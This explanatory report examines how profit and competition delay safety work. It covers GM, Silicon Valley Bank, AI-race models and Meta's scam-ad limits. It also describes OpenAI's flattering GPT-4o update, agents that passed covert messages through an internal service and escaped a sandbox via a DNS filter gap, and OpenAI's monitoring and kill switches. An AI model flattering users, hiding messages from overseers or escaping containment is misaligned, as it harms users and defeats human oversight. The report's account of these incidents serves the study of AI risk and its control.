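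Valukas interviewed more than 230 people and collected 41 million documents, so his account deserves weight, although GM was paying him and his law firm later represented the company in its settlement with prosecutors. Other facts in that settlement make GM's conduct before 2012 look less innocent. The manager responsible for the Cobalt's performance thought the switch might be dangerous and wanted it fixed whatever the cost. In 2005 a senior investigator deliberately kept the word "stall" out of a bulletin to dealers so that the regulator wouldn't notice it. Neither man was thinking of the airbags, but both knew a stall might count as a safety matter.

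Ignorance doesn't fully explain the delay, because GM didn't recall the cars within weeks of learning about the airbags in May 2012. Staff spent 20 months looking for an affordable remedy, enough spare parts and a complete explanation of why only older cars had the fault. They feared damage to GM's business if they told the regulator before they had all the answers. A recall doesn't require a complete explanation, and the law allowed five working days. In November 2013 GM told the regulator that it took 13 days on average to decide on a recall once a case had entered the formal process. The switch case had entered that process two days earlier, and the decision took 87 days.

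Error therefore explains most of the delay up to 2012, and tight budgets made it easier for the error to persist, but the last 20 months of delay were a choice. GM's staff feared that embarrassment and unprepared dealers would harm the business, but there is no sign that they were protecting a particular quarter's profit.

### Silicon Valley Bank: changing the model

Silicon Valley Bank held deposits for technology start-ups and their investors, and its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, while depositors could withdraw their money at any time. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, described what happened in its April 2023 review of the bank's failure.

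The bank measured its exposure by estimating how much a rise in interest rates would reduce the value of its assets minus that of its liabilities. Such an estimate depends on how long a bank expects depositors to stay, because a customer who leaves money at a low fixed rate for years becomes more valuable to the bank when other rates rise.

A bank's assumption about how long deposits will stay can greatly change the loss it calculates when interest rates rise. Suppose a bank has $110 billion of bonds, $100 billion of deposits and so $10 billion of its own capital, and each rise of one percentage point lowers the value of the bonds by 4 per cent. If rates rise by two points, the bonds lose $8.8 billion. If the bank assumes that deposits stay for about a year, the value of what it owes falls by only about $2 billion, so it calculates a loss of $6.8 billion, or 68 per cent of its capital. If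 it assumes three years, the value of what it owes falls by about $6 billion and the calculated loss is only $2.8 billion, or 28 per cent, even though it holds the same bonds and its customers are no more likely to stay.

According to the review, Silicon Valley Bank had intermittently broken its own long-term limits on interest-rate risk since 2017. In April 2022, with rates rising, it dealt with the latest breach by assuming deposits would stay longer. The reviewers found little support for this assumption, because much of the money had arrived recently and rising rates give customers a reason to move it. The bank was also removing its hedges, contracts that would have paid out as rates rose. These covered more than $10 billion of bonds at the end of 2021 and about $500 million a year later.

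On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold and that it planned to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

Of the four cases, this one gives the clearest evidence of financial pressure. The review concluded that managers had acted to maintain short-term profits rather than to control the risk, and that senior executives' pay depended on earnings and shareholder returns but included no measure of risk. The managers also misjudged interest rates. They worried that falling rates would cut the bank's income, so the hedges looked like a waste of money. But that mistake doesn't explain why the bank responded to breaking a limit by changing its assumption about depositors. The Federal Reserve had an interest in blaming the managers, though its review also criticised its own supervisors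 for acting too slowly.

People can also choose a misleading measure without meaning to hide a risk. Kroll and colleagues describe a health-care algorithm that estimated how ill patients were from their past medical costs. Less is spent on Black patients in the United States for the same illness, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers were trying to avoid bias. Timing helps to distinguish the two situations, because the algorithm's developers chose their measure before they had a bad result, while the bank changed its measure after the limit was broken.

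### Why prevention loses

Nelson Repenning and John Sterman explained in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001) why managers keep cutting the work that would prevent their next crisis. When output falls short of a target, people can work harder or take time to improve the process. Working harder helps immediately, while improvement takes time away from production and raises output only later, so managers under pressure cut it first.

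Suppose a factory has ten workers. Eight run the machines and make 10 units each a week, for a total of 80, and the other two maintain the machines. The manager is behind target and moves the two maintenance workers to production, which raises output to 100 units a week. Without maintenance, each worker's weekly output then falls by 0.3 units every week. Total output doesn't drop below 80 until the eighth week. Over a 13-week quarter the factory makes 1,066 units instead of 1,040, so the quarterly report shows a rise of 2.5 per cent.

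The next quarter starts at 61 units a week. If the manager sends two people back to maintenance, output falls further, to about 49, before it can recover. The manager couldn't spare them when output was 80 units a week and will find it much harder now.

Repenning and Sterman describe a cycle they call the capability trap. After a shortfall, managers cut the time spent on prevention. Output rises for a while, but the neglected faults then cause a larger shortfall, and managers cut prevention further. Because output rises soon after they push people harder, managers wrongly conclude that those people had been slacking, and they push again when output falls.

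Their account draws on field studies of companies and on models, so it explains how the loop works but doesn't measure how often companies fall into it. The loop can also occur without a stock market, for example in a hospital or government laboratory with an output target. A quarterly forecast matters because it means results are measured at about the point where the gain is largest. Rewarding staff only for problems they visibly solve is a separate failing, and it leads to too little prevention even under a patient owner.

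Safety testing is in one respect easier to cut than machine maintenance, because managers may get no warning of the harm. A neglected machine slows down, but a software team that stops looking for rare faults may produce as much as before, and will probably record fewer faults, until one of them hurts somebody.

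## How competition puts time pressure on AI developers

An AI developer with no profit forecast to meet can still put off safety work if its managers fear that a close rival will launch first. Customers, researchers and investors tend to move to whichever company has the best model, so a company that falls behind can lose more than a few months' sales. As with the $20 million repair, much of the harm from an accident falls on other people.

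Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, give several reasons why an early lead may last. Users' questions and corrections help a developer improve its model, which attracts more users. A developer can also use its best internal model to build the next one. And customers who have taught an AI agent their habits find it hard to switch. The advantage from users' data may be small, though, if rivals can get similar data or if a model soon stops learning much from it. Nobody has measured how much a month's delay sets back a frontier developer.

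### Why more developers can mean more danger

Much of the later theory builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In their model, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, safety precautions slow a team down. Each team has a reason to cut them to improve its chance of winning, which pushes the others to do the same, even though a disaster would leave every team with nothing. The pressure also depends on enmity, which is how much a team minds a rival winning. At full enmity, a team regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

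*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each company divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe.

A simplified version of the race uses its own equations but keeps the same main ingredients. Suppose *n* developers have equal resources, and each spends a fraction *a* on speed and the rest on safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total speed. The probability of a catastrophe equals the winner's *a*. If there is no catastrophe, the winner earns a prize *V*. If there is one, every developer loses *L*, whoever caused it.

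Each developer adds speed until the gain from a little more equals the cost:

(n − 1)(1 − a)V / (n²a) = (V + L)/n

The left side is the improvement in the developer's chance of winning, multiplied by what winning adds. The right side is the extra danger, which counts only if this developer wins, as it does one time in n. Solving for a gives

a = (n − 1)V / [(2n − 1)V + nL]

Before anyone knows who will win, each developer expects to earn

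(1 − a)V/n − aL

This turns negative when n is greater than 2 + V/L. If the prize and the loss are both $100 billion, the results are:

| Developers | Share spent on speed, and chance of catastrophe | Expected payoff for each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | $20 billion |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | −$9 billion |
| 5 | 29% | −$14 billion |

An earlier version of *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026) describes two opposite effects of adding a rival. With more rivals, extra speed does less to improve a developer's chance of winning. But the developer is also less likely to win, so it worries less about the danger it is adding. In the paper's example, going from two developers to four reduces the gain from extra speed by a quarter and a developer's concern about the added danger by half, so every developer goes faster.

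The four developers would all be better off if nobody were racing, but none gains by quitting alone. If one quits, the other three still race, with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the quitter's expected loss rises from $9 billion to $25 billion. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would affect companies whether they took part or not, so they may as well try to win. Some developers use similar reasoning in their safety frameworks, where they cite marginal risk to justify a release when rivals' systems already create most of the risk.

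If all four agreed to spend only 10 per cent on speed, each could expect to gain $12.5 billion, but one that secretly raised its share to 20 per cent would expect about $18 billion. A developer that could prove it would stay at 22 per cent would reduce its expected loss from $9.1 billion to $8.8 billion, because the others would slow slightly. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that such commitments can benefit the company that makes them. In their full model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this makes AGI more dangerous depends on the number of companies. With few companies, it can improve safety because they have enough resources for both speed and safety.

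### Assumptions that change the result

Polborn (2025), who also co-wrote the 2026 paper, found that adding competitors beyond two makes a race less reckless. In that model, players push an unsafe activity towards an unknown threshold beyond which they might all be destroyed, whereas the companies in the 2026 paper divide a limited budget between speed and safety. The models therefore give different results for whether a fifth developer makes things worse, but in both, the serious trouble begins when a second developer joins the race.

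In the simplified version with three developers, when the loss from a catastrophe rises from $100 billion to $500 billion, the share spent on speed falls from 25 to 10 per cent, but each developer now expects to lose $20 billion. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a worse catastrophe doesn't deter the race at all. It assumes that whoever comes second has no control over what happens next, so even a poor chance of controlling the technology is better than losing. The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* allows for a losing company's unsafe AI to cause the catastrophe too. Winning then offers less protection, and at high levels of risk every company may prefer to pause.

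*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much time a race might save, and at what risk. It models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months to complete this period, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the computing power they may devote to research, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. If only one company follows the limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

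Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a published scenario, so they aren't findings. Gan doesn't measure the strength of competition either. Gan assumes that the companies would choose to put half their computing power into research, finds that impatience and disregard for others' losses explain little of that choice, and attributes the rest to the prize for leading. If developers hurry because they think the danger is small, the model overstates the effect of competition.

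These models explain why a company might race and ask for regulation at the same time. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies may support common rules because the rules would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Governments can be in the race too. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in September 2026 "because the Chinese won't pause". Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita note that countries have an additional reason to hurry, since each also wants to stop the other from winning.

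### When developers wait for a rival to go first

A company can also gain by being second, if it learns from the first company's mistakes. Choi and colleagues model two developers that can each deploy a product now or test it first and deploy later. The product is unsafe with probability λ. A safe product earns a profit of 1 in each period if it has the market to itself. An unsafe one costs its developer L in liability, and the developer then withdraws it. If one developer deploys early and the other follows, the first keeps a share k of the market, which is more than half.

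Suppose the tests catch every fault, so that early deployment teaches nobody anything. A developer alone in the market can expect its first period to bring in

E = (1 − λ) − λL

Its gain from arriving before its rival is

G = δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(k − ½)

Here δ is the weight the developer gives to the second period, and ρ measures how similar the two products' risks are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If E is negative, the developers' combined earnings are highest when both wait. But if G is larger than the expected loss, each deploys early whatever the other does.

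Suppose a profit of 1 represents $1 billion, a product has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe, the liability is $4.5 billion, ρ is one half and both periods have equal weight. The expected early loss is then $100 million. If the first developer keeps 75 per cent of the market, arriving early is worth $180 million, so both rush. Each expects to earn $390 million over the two periods, compared with $440 million if both waited.

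With a market share of 60 per cent, arriving early is worth only $72 million, and each developer rushes only if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. It can happen because two developers that deploy together split the early loss, so each loses less than it would by rushing alone. At 55 per cent, the gain is $36 million and both developers wait.

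Now suppose the two products are so alike that either both are safe or both are unsafe. There is a 25 per cent chance that they are unsafe, and tests catch only three-quarters of unsafe products. The liability is still $4.5 billion, and the first developer to deploy still keeps 60 per cent of the market. If both deploy early, each expects $188 million. If both test first, each expects $129 million. If only one deploys early, it expects $75 million, while its rival learns from the result and expects $300 million. Each would rather the other deployed first, so both wait.

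Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry" because the developers miss out on profit. The public may be better off, since people outside the companies suffer part of the harm from an unsafe product. When that harm is large, it is generally better in Choi and colleagues' model to keep both products off the market until the developers have tested them.

Developers benefit from waiting in this model because a rival can withdraw a faulty product and they can study what went wrong. In the AGI models, the first catastrophe harms everyone and nobody can undo it, so no developer can use the lesson later. Developers may therefore wait for each other over faults like the invoice agent's, which show up in use and can be repaired, but they have no such reason to wait over the dangers they describe as existential. Even when they could repair a fault, developers will rush if they expect most customers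 to stay with whoever arrives first.

### An AI race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company.

In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they tied.

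Anyone who won or tied then risked a setback that wiped out all their points. The chance of this depended on how often that player had chosen Unsafe, and its maximum was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the pair's group.

In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If both always choose Unsafe and the maximum risk is 90 per cent, each can expect about 7. But a player whose rival always chooses Safe can win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe just once, with a 10 per cent chance of losing it, and so gets about 99 points on average. Even at the highest risk, a player who expects the other to choose Safe therefore has good reason to choose Unsafe once.

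Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found practically no difference (0.03 standard deviations). They later added the 10 per cent group, which chose Unsafe more often than the others by about a third of a standard deviation. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices.

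The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round, which would raise a 50 per cent probability to about 70 per cent. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that it doesn't prove one player's choice caused the other's.

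The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant when the analysis accounted for players' first-round choices, and not significant when it didn't. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. A simpler analysis that averaged over these situations also linked being ahead with slightly more Unsafe choices.

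The experiment shows that people will take risks in a race even without shareholders, bonuses or a boss. It can't show how much of that risk-taking comes from competition, because every participant had a rival. A setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI accident can hurt people who had no say, so a real developer might be more reckless than the participants. But a company also has months to decide, safety staff who can object and a reputation to protect beyond a ten-round game, which might make it more cautious.

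### What the market pays for safety

Competition can also reward caution. A business that lets an AI agent make payments will probably leave a supplier whose agent sends its money to a thief. In the model by Choi and colleagues, if both developers deploy early and only one product is safe, the careful or lucky developer gets the whole market in the second period. This reward shrinks as developers' systems become more alike, because similar systems are more likely to fail together.

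According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and discourage people from adopting AI, which gives developers a commercial reason to prevent both. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models when tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year. So companies do spend money on safety while competing. But the developers that added safeguards still released their models, and their actions don't show that they would have accepted a long delay.

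Customers can reward developers only for the safety they can see. They soon notice when an agent makes mistakes every day, but they can't tell a model with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster from one without that flaw. Even developers find the difference hard to measure. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when someone is testing them, so tests before release may miss dangerous abilities. A model can also endanger other people while working reliably for its user, for example by correctly answering a question about making a pathogen.

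Liability can protect those other people by making the developer pay. In the example where both developers rushed, raising the liability from $4.5 billion to just over $5.8 billion would make each wait, whatever the other did. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also finds that well-designed liability can deter unsafe deployment, even when the risk is existential.

It is hard to set the right amount, however. Choi and colleagues calculate that a developer with no rivals makes the best choice for society if it pays

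L = D/(1 + C)

where D is the total harm and C is the benefit to consumers for each dollar of profit. The developer pays less than the full harm because it also ignores part of the benefit. If the harm is $9 billion and consumers gain a dollar for every dollar of profit, the right liability is $4.5 billion, the figure at which the two competitors rushed. Liability that gives a lone developer the right incentives can therefore be too low once it has a rival.

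A court cannot collect more than a company and its insurers can pay. If a developer with $1 trillion in assets and insurance causes $10 trillion of harm, at least $9 trillion goes uncompensated. Once the harm exceeds $1 trillion, the developer's shareholders have nothing more to lose as owners, so the threat of liability gives them no further reason to prevent a larger catastrophe.

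## Launch and pause decisions inside AI companies

People inside a company often disagree about whether anything is wrong with a product, though most models of an AI race assume that every developer knows how dangerous its product is. OpenAI had such a disagreement in April 2025 over an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users who tried the update liked it, but some of the company's expert testers thought it felt wrong. OpenAI released the update and began to roll it back three days later.

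OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's reasons. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The two accounts mostly agree but differ on how clear the testers' warning was.

### How a flattering model passed its tests

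OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company believes that the new signal and other changes weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone.

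Two changes to how a model's answers are scored can each look harmless when tested alone but together favor flattery. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.9. One change makes ratings count for a fifth of the total, and the honest answer still scores higher, by 0.90 to 0.82. A second change of the same size raises their share to two-fifths, and the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.84 to 0.80.

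OpenAI's engineers produced many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing how they responded. The winner was a version known internally as HH. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. The return rate had become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who was overseeing the update.

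The tests that could block a launch at OpenAI dealt mostly with people who might misuse the model. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI relied on experts to notice it while talking to each new model before release, in what staff call a "vibe check".

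OpenAI wrote that some of these testers found the model slightly off, but that they were more concerned about tone and style and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user, and three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts differ on whether testers had already identified the fault when the decision was made or had expressed only a vague unease.

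OpenAI had good test results, but its experts had raised what the company called "subjective flags." It launched because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. NASA's managers had made a similar mistake before the *Challenger* launch.

The users' response was also the wrong evidence for this question. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 people. An A/B test with 100,000 users would include about 70 of them. If a new version drove all 70 away, the return rate would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point, too little for anyone to notice. If it instead made them more dependent on the chatbot, the return rate would rise.

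### The version OpenAI went back to

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was praising them too much. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

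That was a fast response for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Commercial pressure often delays such responses, but here it helped because customers were publicly annoyed by the fault. The company also had an older version ready.

But the older version, GG, released in late March, was too flattering as well. Sam Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. The milder flattery annoyed far fewer people, and its harm didn't show up in test scores as those gains did.

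OpenAI had received an earlier warning about ChatGPT's manner in March, when Altman and other leaders got puzzling emails from people who said the chatbot understood them as no person ever had. Altman forwarded the emails to a few senior colleagues and asked them to investigate. At the time, the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not for signs of distress. The response came about five months after the emails, in August, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default model with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions.

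A few strange emails are weak evidence, so it might be fairer to start counting later. But OpenAI's staff had been arguing about emotional dependence on chatbots since 2020, when they looked into Replika, an app for creating AI companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the company, said some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

OpenAI also had its own research, a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. A rise in daily use is therefore poor evidence that users are doing well. The study doesn't show that heavy use harmed anyone, because unhappy people may use chatbots more.

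The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Nobody can tell from these cases how many would have happened with a less flattering model.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It added tests for sycophancy, began searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and introduced alerts for parents and reminders to take breaks. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the campaign group Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

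Some users found the safer model cold. In mid-October Altman wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. One goal in the accompanying memo was to raise daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. Staff could have reached that with faster answers or new features, without returning to flattery, but they were again being judged on much the same measure on which HH had done well.

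### Meta's limit on lost revenue

Meta also builds large AI models, but the fullest evidence of how it weighs harm against revenue comes from its handling of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. This evidence shows how a company that develops AI can limit a safety team by capping the revenue the team's actions may cost, though it doesn't cover how Meta tests its models.

Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reviewed internal Meta documents written between 2021 and 2025. His report, reprinted in Gulf Times as *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*, found that in late 2024 Meta expected about 10 per cent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, to come from advertisements for scams and banned goods.

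Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95 per cent certain of fraud, a much higher threshold than weighing the harm from fraud against the harm from wrongful bans would usually justify. If the systems are 90 per cent certain about each of 100 advertisers, about 90 of them are frauds, and all 100 stay on the platform. Advertisers bid for space in an auction, and Meta made those that looked suspicious but fell below the threshold pay more to win. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said tests of this policy showed fewer reports of scams and slightly lower advertising revenue. So the higher prices probably deterred some fraud, though the extra money went to Meta and not to the people defrauded.

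The company also set a revenue guardrail, a limit on how much revenue a safety or enforcement team may cost it. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers wasn't allowed to take actions costing more than 0.15 per cent of total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The limit covered scams as well as honest advertisements blocked by mistake. A company has good reason to limit such mistakes, which could ruin a small business, but a limit designed for that purpose would count only the honest advertisements.

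If prohibited advertisements still made up 10 per cent of revenue, they brought in about $9 billion in that half-year, and the ceiling was about 1.5 per cent of that amount. The team could have removed advertisements worth more than the ceiling without exceeding it, because another bidder takes the space when Meta blocks an advertisement. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's targets give this some support. Executives planned to cut the prohibited share from 10.1 per cent of revenue in 2024 to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025, a drop almost 19 times the size of the ceiling. Either they expected other advertisers to replace most of the lost revenue, or other teams were removing many of the advertisements, or the ceiling was less strict than the manager thought.

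Meta's executives chose to reduce scam advertising gradually rather than crack down quickly. A document from 2025 shows concern that abrupt cuts in scam revenue could affect the company's business projections, the kind of pressure described by finance chiefs in Graham and colleagues' study. In a November 2024 document, Meta compared the revenue with the likely penalties. It was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk, and it expected fines of up to $1 billion, less than two months of that revenue. According to the same document, Meta's leaders decided to act only when regulators were about to.

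Stone denied that this was company policy. He called the 10.1 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said Meta had later found the true figure to be lower, but he didn't give that figure. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months.

In 2022, Meta's staff recorded a lack of investment in automatic scam detection, and the company classed scam advertisements as a "low severity" problem. In 2023, safety staff estimated that users sent about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent. Around that time, the company was putting so many resources into virtual reality and AI that it told safety staff to restrict their use of its computers. Executives took their plan for reducing scams to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in October 2024, roughly two years after staff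 recorded the lack of investment.

Meta did act quickly against scams and other banned content from advertisers in China, but then stopped. According to a second Reuters investigation, these advertisers brought in more than $18 billion in 2024, and Meta calculated that 19 per cent of this came from scams and other banned content. A new anti-fraud team cut the share to 9 per cent in the second half of that year. After what a document calls a follow-up from Zuckerberg, the company asked the team to pause and later disbanded it. Meta also lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16 per cent.

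Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg didn't order its disbanding and had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere. Whoever made the decision, Meta seems to have known how to reduce the fraud, since its staff had halved it within six months.

Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* described internal documents that became public in January 2026 through a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, Raul Torrez. According to the filing, Zuckerberg approved letting minores use chatbot companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. If so, the warning reached the chief executive and he overrode it. But the trial was still a month away, so no court had tested these allegations, and the state had an interest in choosing the most damaging documents.

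### Shorter tests in 2025, and the review OpenAI uses now

In April 2025, the month of the GPT-4o update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to evaluate new models, compared with months in the past. The Decoder noted that OpenAI shortly afterwards revised its Preparedness Framework, its published rules for dangerous abilities.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from across the company recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews two reports, one on whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and one on whether the safeguards against that danger work.

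Since then OpenAI has added checks before the public launch. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

OpenAI reviews a model separately before staff use it, because at that stage the model can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. The company tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions, and replays records of past coding sessions to see how it behaves. Before release, OpenAI runs more safety tests, publishes the results and rechecks any alerts from staff use. Outside testers also examine the most capable models.

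A third set of checks applies to training. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have structured safety documents before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Several senior people should review these documents, and each should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese technology report. The run's safety should also count in the performance reviews of the executives responsible for it. OpenAI has started to put these guidelines into practice but says it is still working towards full safety cases. Jasmine Wang, who had co-led that work, was among the three researchers OpenAI dismissed around the same time.

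These reviews cover much more than the one that let HH through. But they don't resolve the complaint of April 2025, because a company can require all these tests and still give its testers only a few days to run them.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

On 4 July 2026, an internal service that OpenAI's systems used to fetch software packages became unstable and stopped. The next day, the company began treating the outage as a security incident. According to 日本時事新聞, AI agents in a cybersecurity test had been writing files to the service to pass messages to one another, and had used it to reach the internet. The same agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

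OpenAI halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let them resume one at a time as it secured them. A second warning came when early tests suggested that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 7 August the company decided that this was possible and extended its monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, the first for any OpenAI model.

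OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed on 18 August that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The post mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no dollar figure. According to the post, the new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Unlike the two-week pause, this expense continues for as long as the company runs the models. OpenAI won't bill customers for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

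The monitoring came with a new rule that staff should pause the activity if the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported the rule. Anyone who wants to continue has to show that the alert is wrong, which reverses the usual burden of proof. At NASA and at OpenAI in 2025, people with doubts had to make the case for stopping.

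On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filter on the system that translates website names into addresses, and used it to send questions to another company's chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the run for another two and a half hours. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the halt came about two hours late. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch failed, so indecision may not have caused the delay.

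The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It says the pause lasted 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October. But in its incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it said it had stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause the others, so work on some of them may have continued for a while after the incident.

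Outside pressure may also have influenced the decision. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the halt came hours after OpenAI disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. Lawmakers and many of OpenAI's own staff were already pressing AI companies to slow down. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) reported that 394 employees had signed a petition on pacing AI development.

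OpenAI used the pause to add two independent layers of network blocking. It has also built a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers' own program has no way to stop it. The system would have helped with a failed kill switch, but it can't shorten the time people take to decide to give the order.

At the end of September, OpenAI went further and abandoned a launch, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports the company's claim that its pause hurt its competitive position. OpenAI hasn't said by how much, and it has an interest in making the harm sound large because it was asking rivals to accept common limits.

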